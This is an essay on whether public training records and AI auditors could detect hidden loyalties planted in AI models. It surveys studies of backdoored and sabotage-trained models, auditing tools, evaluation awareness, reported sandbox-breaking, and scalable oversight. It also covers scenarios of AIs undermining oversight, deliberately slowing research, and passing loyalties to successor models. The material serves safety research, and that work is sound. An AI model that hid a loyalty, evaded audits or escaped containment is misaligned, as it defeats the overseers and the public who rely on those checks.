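Suppose the relevant data is open in the election case. The group pulls out every document that names either candidate and finds a batch of political commentary, supplied by one contractor, that is noticeably favorable to one of them. The company used this batch to train the older model that later judged the chatbot. This is a good lead, but the commentary might have had no effect.

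### Testing the model's behaviour

A slant that is always present is easy to measure, at a cost a university can afford. The group could show the chatbot pairs of debate answers and ask which candidate did better, swapping the names each time so that a fair model would choose each name half the time. With *n* answers, the standard error, which measures the typical effect of chance, is about 0.5/√*n*. If the chatbot chooses one candidate 51% of the time, the slant is two standard errors from zero after 10,000 answers and four after 40,000.

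Now suppose the slant appears in only one conversation in a hundred, and the group does not know which kind. The average shift drops from one percentage point to a hundredth of a point. For a shift that small to reach even two standard errors, the group would need 100 million answers, so it needs some idea of which kinds of conversation to test.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* measured how much such knowledge helps. Its auditors used five techniques, such as asking the model directly or writing the beginning of its answer for it, and collected 30 answers for each combination of model, technique and level of knowledge. They detected nothing when they knew only that models can have secret loyalties, or when they also knew what circumstances triggered the loyalty. When they knew which politician the model served, but not the trigger, the best detection rate was 17%, and about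 3% on the models with diluted training data. Yet the main models acted on their loyalty in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it.

Auditors who know neither the beneficiary nor the trigger could test every plausible pair. With 50 possible beneficiaries and 100 possible triggers, there are 5,000 pairs, and running 20 test conversations for each would take 100,000 conversations. The lists could easily be much longer and might still omit the actual beneficiary or trigger. An election is a relatively easy case because it has only a few plausible beneficiaries. A military model that might be secretly loyal to any of several hundred officials would be much harder to audit.

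AuditBench covers a wider range of behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to confess. The auditor was an AI, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts by chatting with the model, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to generate many varied prompts. On the hardest group of models to audit, the average across all tools was 22.2%. Human experts might do better, since the auditor was a fairly small model, but they would need much longer to examine 56 models.

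A person did succeed at an easier problem. Treutlein and colleagues took a version of Claude with inside knowledge of Anthropic and trained three copies of it to sabotage the company's work. A researcher received about 2,100 test conversations from these three models and two harmless ones, along with an AI agent's reports. The researcher, who did not know which were which, identified all five correctly in under two hours. The agent's summaries and scores had exposed only one saboteur, and the researcher caught the other two by reading the most worrying conversations. This is encouraging, but nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing or to recognise a test.

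The newest method tries to reveal a behaviour without finding its trigger. Kane and colleagues reasoned that a model should learn a behaviour it already has more readily than a new one. They fine-tune copies of the suspect model and a control model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but allow only a small random share of the adjustable weights to change. When 5% of the weights could change, each of the five models with a bad behaviour learned it more strongly than its control did. Even without the controls, the method could match four of the five to the right behaviour, because each responded much more to examples of its own behaviour than to examples of the others.

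The method also worked on a flaw that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with downloadable weights, sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Fine-tuning on this behaviour with 5% of the adjustable weights free to change had 64% of the effect of training them all. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that a large search had not found in the model.

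Our university group could use this method by training one copy of the chatbot to praise each candidate and seeing which copy changes more readily. The group would have to guess the beneficiary but not the trigger, which suits an election. However, Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit. The closest they came to testing a loyalty was with a model that praised Anthropic researchers' work regardless of its quality.

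### Looking inside the model

Behaviour tests can only sample what a model does. The model's weights determine its behaviour even in situations nobody has tested, but they are hard to read. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the numbers a model computes into features, many of which match a topic a person can name.

A sparse autoencoder can give an auditor a good hint. One AuditBench model had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The auditor found it in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with the model, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. But two tools that only generated prompts found the bias in 15 of 16 attempts.

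Tools for reading or altering a model's internals performed disappointingly across the benchmark. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the type of model easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four points on models with stronger training against confessing. Sometimes the auditor had the evidence but misread it. One tool, which pushes a model's internal numbers towards honesty, often made models admit to faults they did not have. This could do serious harm in an election, because the group might accuse a company of a plot based on a false confession.

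How easily auditors can detect a trait may depend on where in the model it sits. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) looked for traits that had passed from one model to another. When the trait was a preference for a particular word, the test separated affected models from unaffected ones with a score of at least 0.996, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. The auditors did not need to know the word in advance. But a behaviour carried in the body of the network went completely undetected. By analogy, the group might detect a fondness for a candidate's name but miss a habit of describing every issue as the candidate would.

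Because the weights would stay secret, the group would have to run its tools inside the research data centre and take out only the results. Publication alone would therefore not be enough to find hidden loyalties, and the group would also need the right to run experiments.

### Retraining without the suspect part

The earlier steps can identify a possible cause, such as the contractor's commentary, but they can't show that it caused the slant. To find out, the group could retrain the model in the same way but without the commentary, and see whether the slant disappears.

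Researchers already do this on a small scale. Kim and Choi removed only the difference between the scores of a judge with a hidden preference and those of a judge without it, and the student no longer acquired the preference. Souly and colleagues changed only the number of planted documents, and they trained each version three times because training runs can differ by chance. The university group would also have to repeat its training runs, or it might mistake chance variation for the effect of the commentary.

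Several full training runs of a leading chatbot would be far too expensive for a university. It would be cheaper to start from a copy saved partway through training, before the suspect data came in, and repeat only the rest. Souly and colleagues did something similar with Pythia, an older family of open models. They could reproduce its exact training procedure because its developers had published the code, the intermediate copies and the other settings needed to resume. This is probably the clearest practical demonstration of why a full training record is useful.

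Training only an add-on is cheaper than training all the weights, but it can give misleading results. When Nief and colleagues switched from the first method to the second, subliminal learning disappeared. A group that used the cheaper method to check a fully trained model could see an effect that the original training did not produce, or miss one that it did. The company also can't rely on further training with clean data to fix the existing model. Souly and colleagues tried this for at least 1,700 steps on models with a planted response, and the response faded slowly and at different speeds.

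If the slant survives retraining, the commentary might not cause it, or another source might also produce it. To tell which, the group would have to remove several suspected sources together and then put them back one at a time.

Suppose that in the election case, the group retrains the older model without the commentary, uses the new version to score the chatbot's political answers, and repeats the last stage of the chatbot's training. The slant disappears in all three runs. The group now knows where the slant came from, and the company can remove it. But this doesn't show that the company wanted the slant. The contractor might have chosen the articles because they were well written, or an executive might have wanted the slant and left no trace except an ordinary purchase order.

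### Would total transparency kill the threat?

The AI Futures Project claims that openness "basically kills" hidden loyalties because a company that lied about its model's values would leave evidence that anyone could follow. The project makes an exception if the American and Chinese governments agree to keep secrets from everyone else.

For models that people design, the claim is right about crude loyalties but too strong about subtle ones. An explicit instruction or a biased scoring rule would be very hard to hide from a candidate's opponents. But a competent search could miss a bias that came from another model's scores or from unpublished data. The published experiments mostly involve small models with a single planted behaviour, and auditors still missed many of these behaviours.

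A better argument for the claim is that openness could deter people even if the checks are unreliable. Unlike the saboteurs and loyal models in these experiments, an executive has something to lose. Under total transparency, the executive would have to hide the loyalty from employees, rival companies and political opponents, who could all examine the same record. The record would also remain available after the first audit, so a method published next year could expose a loyalty planted today.

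The risk of a later audit deters plotters most when they need the secret to last. A company that wants to keep its customers for ten years has good reason to fear an audit in year three, but someone who wants to win one election or seize power once only needs to stay undetected until then. Deterrence also requires a penalty, and courts usually want proof of intent, which the training record may not contain in the grey cases that Kokotajlo expects.

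## Why the check fails when systems exceed human understanding

In the election example, the university group needed months to trace one slant in a chatbot that people had designed. In the summer, the company replaces it with a model that its AI systems designed in three weeks, and again publishes the full record. The group can open the files, but it may no longer be able to find a hidden loyalty in them.

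Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, so testing it means assembling it from interviews with Kokotajlo and from his colleagues' working notes. The most complete statement is in Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours. He thinks people can control today's AIs, to the extent they can, because they have had time to get used to them and the AIs are not that smart. He then describes a lab in the middle of an intelligence explosion, where AIs run research projects that the staff don't really understand and rely on the AIs to summarise. The newest AI belongs to a paradigm that another AI invented last week, and that AI came from a two-month-old paradigm that people didn't understand either. In that situation, he says, "we won't even be able to diagnose what went wrong".

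Kokotajlo was talking about misalignment, and some of his points apply to hidden loyalties better than others. The premise about the stakes applies easily, because more capable AIs will probably be given more work in companies, ministries and armies. The dispute is mostly about whether outsiders need to understand a record to find a hidden loyalty in it, and whether a fast takeoff would be too fast for them to keep up.

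### Seeing a record and understanding it

A person has seen a training record if they can open its files. For this check, they understand it if they can say which part of the training produced a behaviour and predict what the model would do without that part, and retraining confirms their answer. People can understand a record to different degrees, but publishing it doesn't guarantee that they understand it at all.

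Kokotajlo describes how a company could disguise a dangerous training run as harmless alignment research, and a government auditor might approve it because only an expert would see what it was. He therefore argues for publication, since rival companies employ such experts. That is a good argument as long as the experts exist. If nobody understands the method well enough to see through the disguise, showing the run to the whole world instead of five auditors doesn't help.

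Even a company with full access to its own model could fail to explain the model's behaviour. Suppose the chatbot's maker notices that its newest model writes weaker briefings on one candidate's policies than on the other's. Staff confirm the gap with matched tasks and find that it grew during reinforcement learning. But thousands of changes took effect in that stage, and none of them refers to either candidate, so the staff still can't say what caused the gap, even though they have seen the whole record.

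Kokotajlo allows for a somewhat similar case, in which people might have no idea how a bias got into a model, even with a public record, but still be certain that nobody inserted it deliberately. That certainty would be hard to reach here, because any of the thousands of changes could have caused the bias, and somebody might have chosen one of them for its effect.

Thousands of outsiders with the same access might find the cause sooner than the staff would. But until somebody finds it, the record doesn't show whether anyone introduced the bias deliberately.

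### When AIs write the code and the data

AIs already write a lot of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the more they write, the smaller the share that people can read. If an engineer can read a day's code in twenty minutes, and AIs then produce fifty times as much, reading it all would take nearly seventeen hours.

How well people can follow AI research depends more on who chooses the experiments than on who writes the code. An engineer who chooses the experiments can roughly follow the research even if an AI writes all the code. That becomes much harder when the AI chooses the experiments too.

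Neither company had fully automated its research when Kokotajlo spoke to Lawfare in August 2026, so the premise that AIs will exceed human understanding is partly a forecast. He put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 50%.

Investigators' main advantage against planted loyalties is that somebody had to plant them, and AI-led research weakens that advantage. When a person adds a scoring rule that praises one candidate, the change log records who did it, and investigators can ask that person why. If AI agents make 40,000 changes in three weeks, the log instead gives a plausible explanation for each change, written by an agent. An executive who wants a slant may not need to intervene in any of them. In the *Loyalty Capture* experiments, models tilted their advice toward their boss's interests without being told to. If the agents did the same for the executive in charge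 of them, the successor model could end up with a slant that nobody had ordered.

Training data is also hard to check. Kokotajlo says AI companies probably train on many coding exercises that no one can solve in the intended way, so a model earns its reward only if it cheats. The companies keep finding these exercises and fixing or removing them, but a perfectly clean dataset isn't their top priority while they race. If they struggle to clean up their own exercises, even though anyone with the data can see the flaws, outsiders will struggle more with a far larger collection that AIs wrote for other AIs.

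A worldwide crowd of experts would help more with the volume of material to check than with its difficulty, because thousands of people can each check a piece of a design without anyone grasping how the pieces work together. Airliners are also too complicated for one person to know in full, but engineers cope because at least one of them understands each part. An AI-designed training method might have important parts that no person understands.

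### When the reasoning is no longer in words

A readable chain of thought is very useful for checking a model. Kokotajlo compares a model on a long task to someone who writes a note, forgets everything, and later finds the note. The model can only carry information over from much earlier through the words it wrote, so it would be hard to keep a complicated plot out of them. A model with opaque reasoning would pass its internal numbers forward instead.

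Total research transparency would reveal less if models stopped reasoning in words, even if nobody changed the rules. In the AI Futures Project's design, chains of thought go into a database that anyone can query, while the numbers a model computes as it runs go into a database that no human can look inside. The models' reasoning would therefore move from the open database to the closed one. Outsiders could still buy compute and run tools on those numbers, but tools for reading a model's internals gave disappointing results even in AuditBench, where researchers had planted the behaviours the tools were meant to find.

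The four companies that told METR they did not use opaque reasoning may soon adopt it if it works better. If it were five times more efficient, a figure Kokotajlo offers only as an illustration, a company that kept using readable reasoning would need five times the compute for the same results.

A model's reasoning can also become less informative while staying in plain English. If a company rewards a model for how its reasoning looks, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, whether or not it reflects what drives its answers. Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence that several companies have reported accidentally training on chains of thought.

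Openness would help more with opaque reasoning than with AI-written code, because outside experts could easily recognise the switch to opaque reasoning. In his Lawfare interview, Kokotajlo imagines people noticing that a data centre has started such research and arguing about whether to stop it, since it might invalidate many safety cases. But somebody would need the power to stop it. And if the new design is five times more efficient, banning it would slow progress a lot and so act as a pacing limit.

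### When models recognise a test

Perhaps people don't need to understand a model to check it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see what it did. Outsiders could likewise judge an AI by its behaviour in millions of tests.

The comparison breaks down because an AI, unlike a drug, can sometimes tell that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Very few of those tests therefore showed how the model acts when it has no suspicion of being tested, though the figure doesn't show that the model believed it was being tested or behaved any better as a result.

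How badly tests mislead depends on how much more often a model suspects a test during testing than in real use. For example, a model might act on a hidden loyalty in 10% of the relevant conversations where it doesn't suspect a test. If it is suspicious in 96% of tests, testers will see the loyalty in 0.4% of their relevant conversations. If it is suspicious in only 20% of real conversations, users will see it in 8% of theirs, which is twenty times as often. If it is as suspicious in real use as in tests, the tests are accurate and the loyalty does little harm. Of these figures, only the 96% comes from a real measurement, and the rate of suspicion in real use is hard to measure.

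Good test results are also harder to interpret when a model may suspect it is being tested. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Better training probably explains much of the improvement, and Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. However, Mythos 5.2's outputs included suspicion of a test more often than those of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

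This undermines the university group's easiest check, because thousands of debate answers with the candidates' names swapped look exactly like a test. The group could disguise its questions as ordinary chats, or study real conversations that users agree to share. The fine-tuning method of Kane and colleagues might also help, because the group wouldn't need to find the situation that triggers the slant.

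Kokotajlo's broader worry is about failures that become obvious only when it is too late. Engineers normally improve a product by watching it fail and fixing the cause. A model that can detect that its goals differ from what people want, and when people are watching, may not fail visibly until noticing the failure no longer helps.

### When one generation trains the next

A loyalty that somebody plants in one model could pass to its successor. The older model may write training examples for the new one, score its answers, write the code that monitors it, and summarise the results for staff. Each job is a chance to pass the loyalty on, and research on subliminal learning suggests that a model can sometimes pass on a preference through data that looks harmless.

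*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes something like this at a fictional company called OpenBrain. AIs do more and more of the company's work, while its managers are sidelined and shrink in number. One AI, Agent-4, subtly undermines human oversight while it prepares to shape its successor, Agent-5. Agent-4 does this because it is misaligned, but a model with a hidden loyalty could do the same for whomever it serves.

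In the hopeful version of this process, people align one AI, it aligns the next, and so on up to superintelligence. Kokotajlo objects that this chain of trust fails at the start because current AIs are not aligned. The objection is weaker for hidden loyalties, since a thorough audit of a model that people designed might show that it probably has none. But the audit would clear only the first model. An AI with an accidental flaw might still train its successor badly, and somebody could introduce a new loyalty in a later model.

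Passing on a loyalty may be difficult too, because an AI that wants a loyal successor has to solve its own alignment problem. Kokotajlo recalls a war game, one of about 100 that the AI Futures Project has run, in which misaligned AIs couldn't work out how to align the next generation even to themselves. They deliberately slowed their research while the humans pushed them to go faster. The game is weak evidence, but the same difficulty would apply to passing on a loyalty. If each generation has an 80% chance of passing it on, the loyalty survives ten generations only about 11% of the time, compared with about 90% if the chance is 99%. More capable AIs would presumably be better at this, so the odds might improve with each generation while people become less able to check.

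An executive who planted a loyalty in the spring chatbot would also have trouble checking whether it carried over to the summer model, whose training they might understand no better than the university group does. The new model might serve a distorted version of the executive's wishes or only pretend to be loyal. That risk could deter a careful plotter, but it doesn't make everyone else much safer. A distorted loyalty in a powerful system is a kind of misalignment, and the public would have no better way to find it.

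A secret loyalty might also come from outside the company that builds the AI. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises some very rough notes on how a responsible company with a lead of a few months might get through an intelligence explosion. In the notes, the company's AIs take over the management of its research, and one way they might then stop competitors is through "secret loyalties in competitor AI projects". If that happened, the competitor could publish an honest record of everything its staff did, and nobody searching it would find a guilty employee.

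### Old records stay readable

A defender of openness could reply that old records stay readable even as new ones become harder to read. The record of the spring chatbot will be just as clear in ten years, and investigators will have better tools by then. They could find out who planted a loyalty, and governments could go back to the last model that people understood.

These benefits are a good reason to start publishing records early. But an old record can do more to raise suspicion about a new model than to show that it is safe. If the group finds a loyalty in the spring chatbot, everyone has a reason to distrust the models it helped train. If the group finds nothing, the summer model could still have a loyalty, because it had new data, judges and designers. Hindsight may also come too late. Kokotajlo thinks that with perfect information people could probably see afterwards which training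 step had led to the wrong values, but by then ministries and newspapers might have used the model for a year.

Going back to an earlier model also gets harder. A government that has rebuilt its tax office around the summer model may find that the spring model can't do the job. It would then have to choose between a system it doesn't trust and no system. An army would face the same choice with more at stake, because rivals might keep their newer models.

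People may not know when they have stopped understanding the records. *The Checklist*, an essay on what success at AI safety would involve, describes an early phase in which AI mostly succeeds in human-like ways that people "can at least loosely follow and understand". It predicts that this phase will arrive gradually and perhaps end abruptly. The roadmap notes predict that companies will probably never decide to hand control to AIs, but will keep scaling up until their staff are too slow to track what is happening. Someone who reads clear AI-written summaries daily might not notice when that happens.

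### The claim for openness assumed a slowdown

None of this contradicts the AI Futures Project, whose claim that openness "basically kills" hidden loyalties is part of a plan to slow AI down. In the project's scenario, the plan delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It bans rapid automated self-improvement and keeps progress closer to the pace of the last couple of decades, then holds AI at roughly the level of the best human experts for several years. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, describes a near-total pause in the growth of AI's cognitive abilities from around 2035.

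Under *AI 2040 Plan A*, outsiders would spend most of the 2030s reading about AIs that are no better than the best people in each field, and those people could often judge whether the AIs' work was right. In the discussion under the plan, one of its authors told a critic that the story largely depends on "a huge amount of time with ~human level AIs" that many people could use for years. If the AIs became superhuman within months, most of that time would disappear.

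Cotra's case for openness was also a response to Plan A, and her claim about secret loyalties is more modest than the project's. She doesn't say whether openness would still work if AIs improved themselves as fast as they could. So the argument that openness needs a pacing limit doesn't really refute either of openness's main defenders. It shows that we can't expect openness to work as well without the plan's slowdown.

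A slowdown without openness could also go wrong. In roughly two of the project's war games, governments restricted the compute for AI development but couldn't see what companies were using it for. Few people could work with the AIs, so alignment research made little progress for a couple of years. Then a new administration lifted the limit, and misaligned AIs took over. This is weak evidence, because the project has run only about ten games that start from something like Plan A, and the players' expectations shape the results. But it makes sense that time helps less when few people can use it to study the systems.

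### What slowing down would and would not restore

A slowdown would give people time to finish their checks. The university group needed several training runs to show that the contractor's commentary caused the slant, and that work would be useless if the company replaced the model halfway through. Kokotajlo expects that people will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and may have to redo training runs with a different design.

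Pacing limits would also let companies choose designs that people can read. A tenfold loss of efficiency could ruin a company in a race, but Kokotajlo thinks it might delay a company by only a year or two under Plan A, where the amount of compute keeps growing. Developers could keep the chain of thought and even redesign models to rely on it more. He imagines textbooks that explain where in training a model first learns the concept of honesty and which later part makes it act on that concept. Anyone who could write such a textbook would understand the training record well enough to look for a hidden loyalty.

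But the extra time from a slowdown doesn't make a model's weights readable, and people might spend ten years on the problem without solving it. A loyalty planted in a model before the slowdown would remain until someone found it or replaced the model. Evaluation awareness wouldn't go away by itself either, because models already in use have it. Kokotajlo's greatest fear about Plan A is that regulators will approve a dangerous AI that they mistake for a safe one. He considers this most likely early in the deal, when regulators and scientists have had the least time to learn.

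A limit on how smart AIs can be also doesn't limit how much they produce. Kokotajlo describes a billion human-level AIs thinking at 100 times human speed. That is as much thinking as 100 billion people could do, and people could read only a tiny fraction of the results. To understand all the important work, people would have to make the AIs wait. The roadmap notes accept this for the period before AIs take over managing research. They say control would be "bottlenecked by human understanding", so smarter AIs wouldn't speed up the research, because the company would have to hold back their work until people had checked it.

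The slowdown in Plan A is meant to be temporary. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment even in a decade, so he wants people to use the slowdown to build expert-level AIs that are honest enough to do most of the research. People could study the first of those AIs closely, but after that, the AIs themselves would do much of the checking.

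## Handing the checking to other AI systems

People may be unable to follow the record of the summer chatbot, but another AI might be able to. The obvious candidate is the university group's retrained version of the old chatbot, which no longer has the slant that the group traced to its source in the spring. Thousands of copies of it could read all 40,000 changes behind the summer chatbot, search the data and run experiments. If they found nothing wrong, the summer chatbot could audit the autumn one, and so on.

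Using AI systems as auditors is the strongest argument for openness without a pacing limit. AI auditors run on the same chips as AI researchers, so checking could speed up along with research. If a law reserved a fifth of every data centre's compute for audits, a tenfold increase in compute for research would come with a tenfold increase for checking. The auditors would still need openness, because they can't read secret records. Under total research transparency, each candidate's supporters could send in an auditor they chose, so nobody would have to rely on the company's own account.

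### Does the first auditor have to be perfect?

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that an AI that starts out honest, wise and capable enough would make the next generation more so, and small faults would shrink over time. Deferring here means letting AIs make the strategic decisions and do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors. The essay calls the range of good starting points the "Basin of Good Deference". AIs that start anywhere in this range would improve, much as a ball released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom.

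The essay tentatively puts the chance of success above 90% if the AIs get a good start, even with only about a month's lead over rival projects and other dangers. It recommends handing over to AIs no smarter than top human experts, partly because people can oversee them more easily than smarter ones. Such AIs might already run more than 30 times faster than people.

The estimate depends heavily on the good start. The essay assumes that people have separately dealt with scheming AIs, poisoned training data, human adversaries trying to hijack the AI, and models that behave differently in tests. Those are the main ways a hidden loyalty could get into the first auditor and stay unnoticed, so the estimate doesn't cover an auditor that might have one.

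The same process could also make a hidden loyalty last when it might otherwise fade after a few generations. A capable model that secretly serves an executive would try to make its successors serve the executive better, and each generation could correct the mistakes of the one before.

Redwood Research considers a rushed handover hugely risky and would much prefer more time, but thinks rushing is probably the best strategy available if nobody can get that time.

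### From honest AIs to guaranteed ones

Kokotajlo's chain of trust, as he described it to 80,000 Hours, starts more slowly. People first develop AIs that match top human experts and have an extremely strong aversion to lying. They use ordinary science, changing the training and studying how the AIs change. He is optimistic that this would work given a couple of years, a huge investment and the freedom to retrain or redesign the models.

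These AIs would be honest, but nobody could prove they would stay honest. They would still be neural networks, and might behave differently in situations nobody had tested. An honest AI could also make a mistake when designing its successor.

A huge workforce of these AIs would then look for something stronger, such as new mathematics for proving how an AI will behave, or a system designed so that people can understand it from the ground up. The resulting AI might be only partly a neural network, or not one at all. Once people deeply trusted it, it could design a successor that was "strictly better in all the ways", and that one could design the next.

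Kokotajlo thinks a robust solution of this kind probably exists, but he isn't sure, so Plan A lets governments extend its planned pause at expert level for as long as they need. He wants a couple of years for the first step, which a takeoff of a few months would not allow, so his chain of trust is itself an argument for slowing down.

### How a weaker judge could check a stronger AI

In either version, a model usually has to certify a system more capable than itself. Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker overseer, human or AI, can supervise a stronger system.

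The best-known method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides who is right. Proponents hope that recognising a flaw is easier than finding one. In the election case, one AI might argue that a change to the scoring rules favours a candidate, while the other defends it. The judge could then examine that one change instead of all 40,000.

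Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in earlier experiments were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The consultant caused many of the human judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence. An auditor with a hidden loyalty could do the same in a long report that seems helpful.

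Debate helps only if one side tries to expose the flaw. If both debaters are copies of the summer model and share its loyalty, they could argue fiercely about harmless changes and never mention the harmful one.

### What happens as the gap grows

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how oversight changes with the difference in ability between an overseer and the opponent it tries to stop. Language models played four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret enemy by talking and voting. In Debate, a judge has to pick the right answer after two AIs argue. In Backdoor Code, the opponent hides a fault in a program and the overseer inspects the code. In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape while a monitor tries to contain it.

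The researchers measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two players' ratings differ by *d* points, the weaker one should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)), so a player 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. Each model had a general rating, based on a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and separate ratings for how well it played each side of each game. The separate ratings matter because a game can favour the overseer, as when a fairly weak model is still good at spotting a backdoor.

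They then estimated how well a trusted model could oversee one with a general rating 400 points higher. The trusted model could work through intermediate models, each checking the next, and the estimates use the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success across a 400-point gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Identify the secret enemy | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right one of two answers | 51.7% |
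| Backdoor Code | Notice the hidden fault | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent the AI's escape | 9.4% |

Success in Debate looks much higher than in the other three games, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Success in all four games generally falls further as the gap widens.

These percentages are extrapolated from models whose ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a span of only 274 points. Within that range, even the best attackers in Backdoor Code won little more than half their games against the weakest overseers. Stronger attackers wrote more backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to spot. The games were also simple. Each backdoor was in a single short program and was often obvious to people, and the models took adversarial roles because the researchers told them to. The study gives good reason to worry about large gaps between attackers and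 overseers, but the 10% figure isn't a forecast for real audits.

Engels and colleagues also show that smaller steps help only up to a point, because each extra step makes the individual checks easier but adds another chance to fail. In one example, the overseer would have a 400-point advantage in the game against an opponent of equal general ability, and general ability improves both sides' play at the same rate. The overseer then wins 50% of the time against an opponent whose general ability is 400 points higher. With one intermediate model, each step covers 200 points and succeeds about 76% of the time, so both succeed about 58% of the time. With two, each step succeeds about 82% of the time, but all three succeed only about 56% of the time.

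### Newer experiments with debate

Debate has done better in some later experiments. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI solved a programming or logic problem, another criticised the solution, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five groups of models, the critic made the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

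The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two failures, the critic was only about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to accept its claims without checking them. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit, so one good independent criticism provided most of the gain.

This suggests a useful test for an auditor before anyone relies on it. However, Elasky and colleagues could mark every answer automatically, and no answer key exists for whether the summer chatbot has a hidden loyalty. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to such questions.

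People may benefit from debate more reliably than weaker AIs do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions about little-known scientific and technical developments, each with two possible answers. The researchers chose judges so that about half began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single consultant did not help. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that might be due to chance.

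The improvement among people is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above guessing and is too low to justify certifying a model for military use. The result also comes from people reading short debates on questions with known answers. If debate works better with human judges, using it would keep people involved in the checking, and they would again be unable to keep up with a fast takeoff.

The best method may also depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes an alternative in which two AI advisers work together to resolve their disagreement. Compared with debate, it raised the weakest judges' performance by 6.3% on average but lowered that of two stronger groups by 3.7% and 2.8%. The weakest judges apparently found an agreed answer easier to check than a clever argument. But agreement between the advisers offers little protection against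 a hidden loyalty that both share.

### Small errors over ten generations

Even a low error rate compounds over a chain of audits. Let *e* be the chance that a new model has a serious flaw, such as a hidden loyalty, and that a sound auditor passes it. If *e* is the same for every generation and the results are independent, the chance of getting through ten generations without such a mistake is (1 − *e*)^10.

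A chain of ten generations succeeds about 60% of the time if each generation has a 5% error rate, and about 90% of the time if the rate is 1%. To keep the total risk near 1%, each generation's error rate would have to be about 0.1%. If a new generation arrived every three weeks, like the summer chatbot, all ten would be finished in seven months.

It would be hard to show that an auditor was that good. If it finds every one of *n* planted loyalties, researchers can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 3/*n* of similar ones. They would need to plant about 3,000 loyalties to show a miss rate below 0.1%. If they knew that only one new model in ten had a serious flaw, a miss rate of 1% would be low enough, and 300 planted loyalties might be enough to show it. AuditBench has only 56 models, and its auditor often failed. Real loyalties might also be harder to find than planted ones.

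The calculation may be too pessimistic if auditors improve from one generation to the next, as Redwood Research hopes, or too optimistic if auditors improve more slowly than new models become harder to understand. The assumption that steps are independent could also be wrong, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that links between steps could reduce or worsen errors in practice.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that every auditor in the chain has the same blind spot, and that they otherwise make no mistakes. Each generation's error rate is still 5%, but a chain of ten generations now succeeds 95% of the time, instead of the 60% expected if errors were independent, because either all the auditors have the blind spot or none do. If they all have it, no later auditor will notice the mistake.

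### When every auditor has the same flaw

Shared flaws do more harm when several auditors check the same model. If three auditors each miss 10% of hidden loyalties, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same loyalty only 0.1% of the time. But if half of each auditor's misses come from a blind spot they all share, all three miss the same loyalty about 5% of the time, fifty times as often, and adding a hundred more auditors would barely reduce that rate.

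Total research transparency could make shared flaws more common. If a company publishes a better training method, its competitors can adopt it immediately, along with any flaw nobody has noticed. The candidates' supporters might then hire AI auditors from three companies and get three models trained the same way. In the experiments on subliminal learning, hidden preferences spread most readily between closely related models. A plotter could also study the published audit methods and practise evading them, though any practice inside a research data centre would leave a record.

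Carro and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that more auditors may not help much. Adding AI judges didn't significantly improve the group's accuracy with any of the methods they tried for combining judges. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. More varied panels showed the opposite pattern. This suggests that the variety of judges matters more than their number, though the experiment didn't test for hidden loyalties or for flaws that spread through a published recipe.

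Plan A would preserve some variety by letting companies keep large parts of their training data private. Governments could go further and pay for auditors built with different data and designs, even if they perform a little worse. They could also keep older auditors in service, because a flaw introduced in July can't have affected a model that has been in storage since May. But the older an auditor gets, the further it falls behind the models it checks.

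### Could a proof replace trust?

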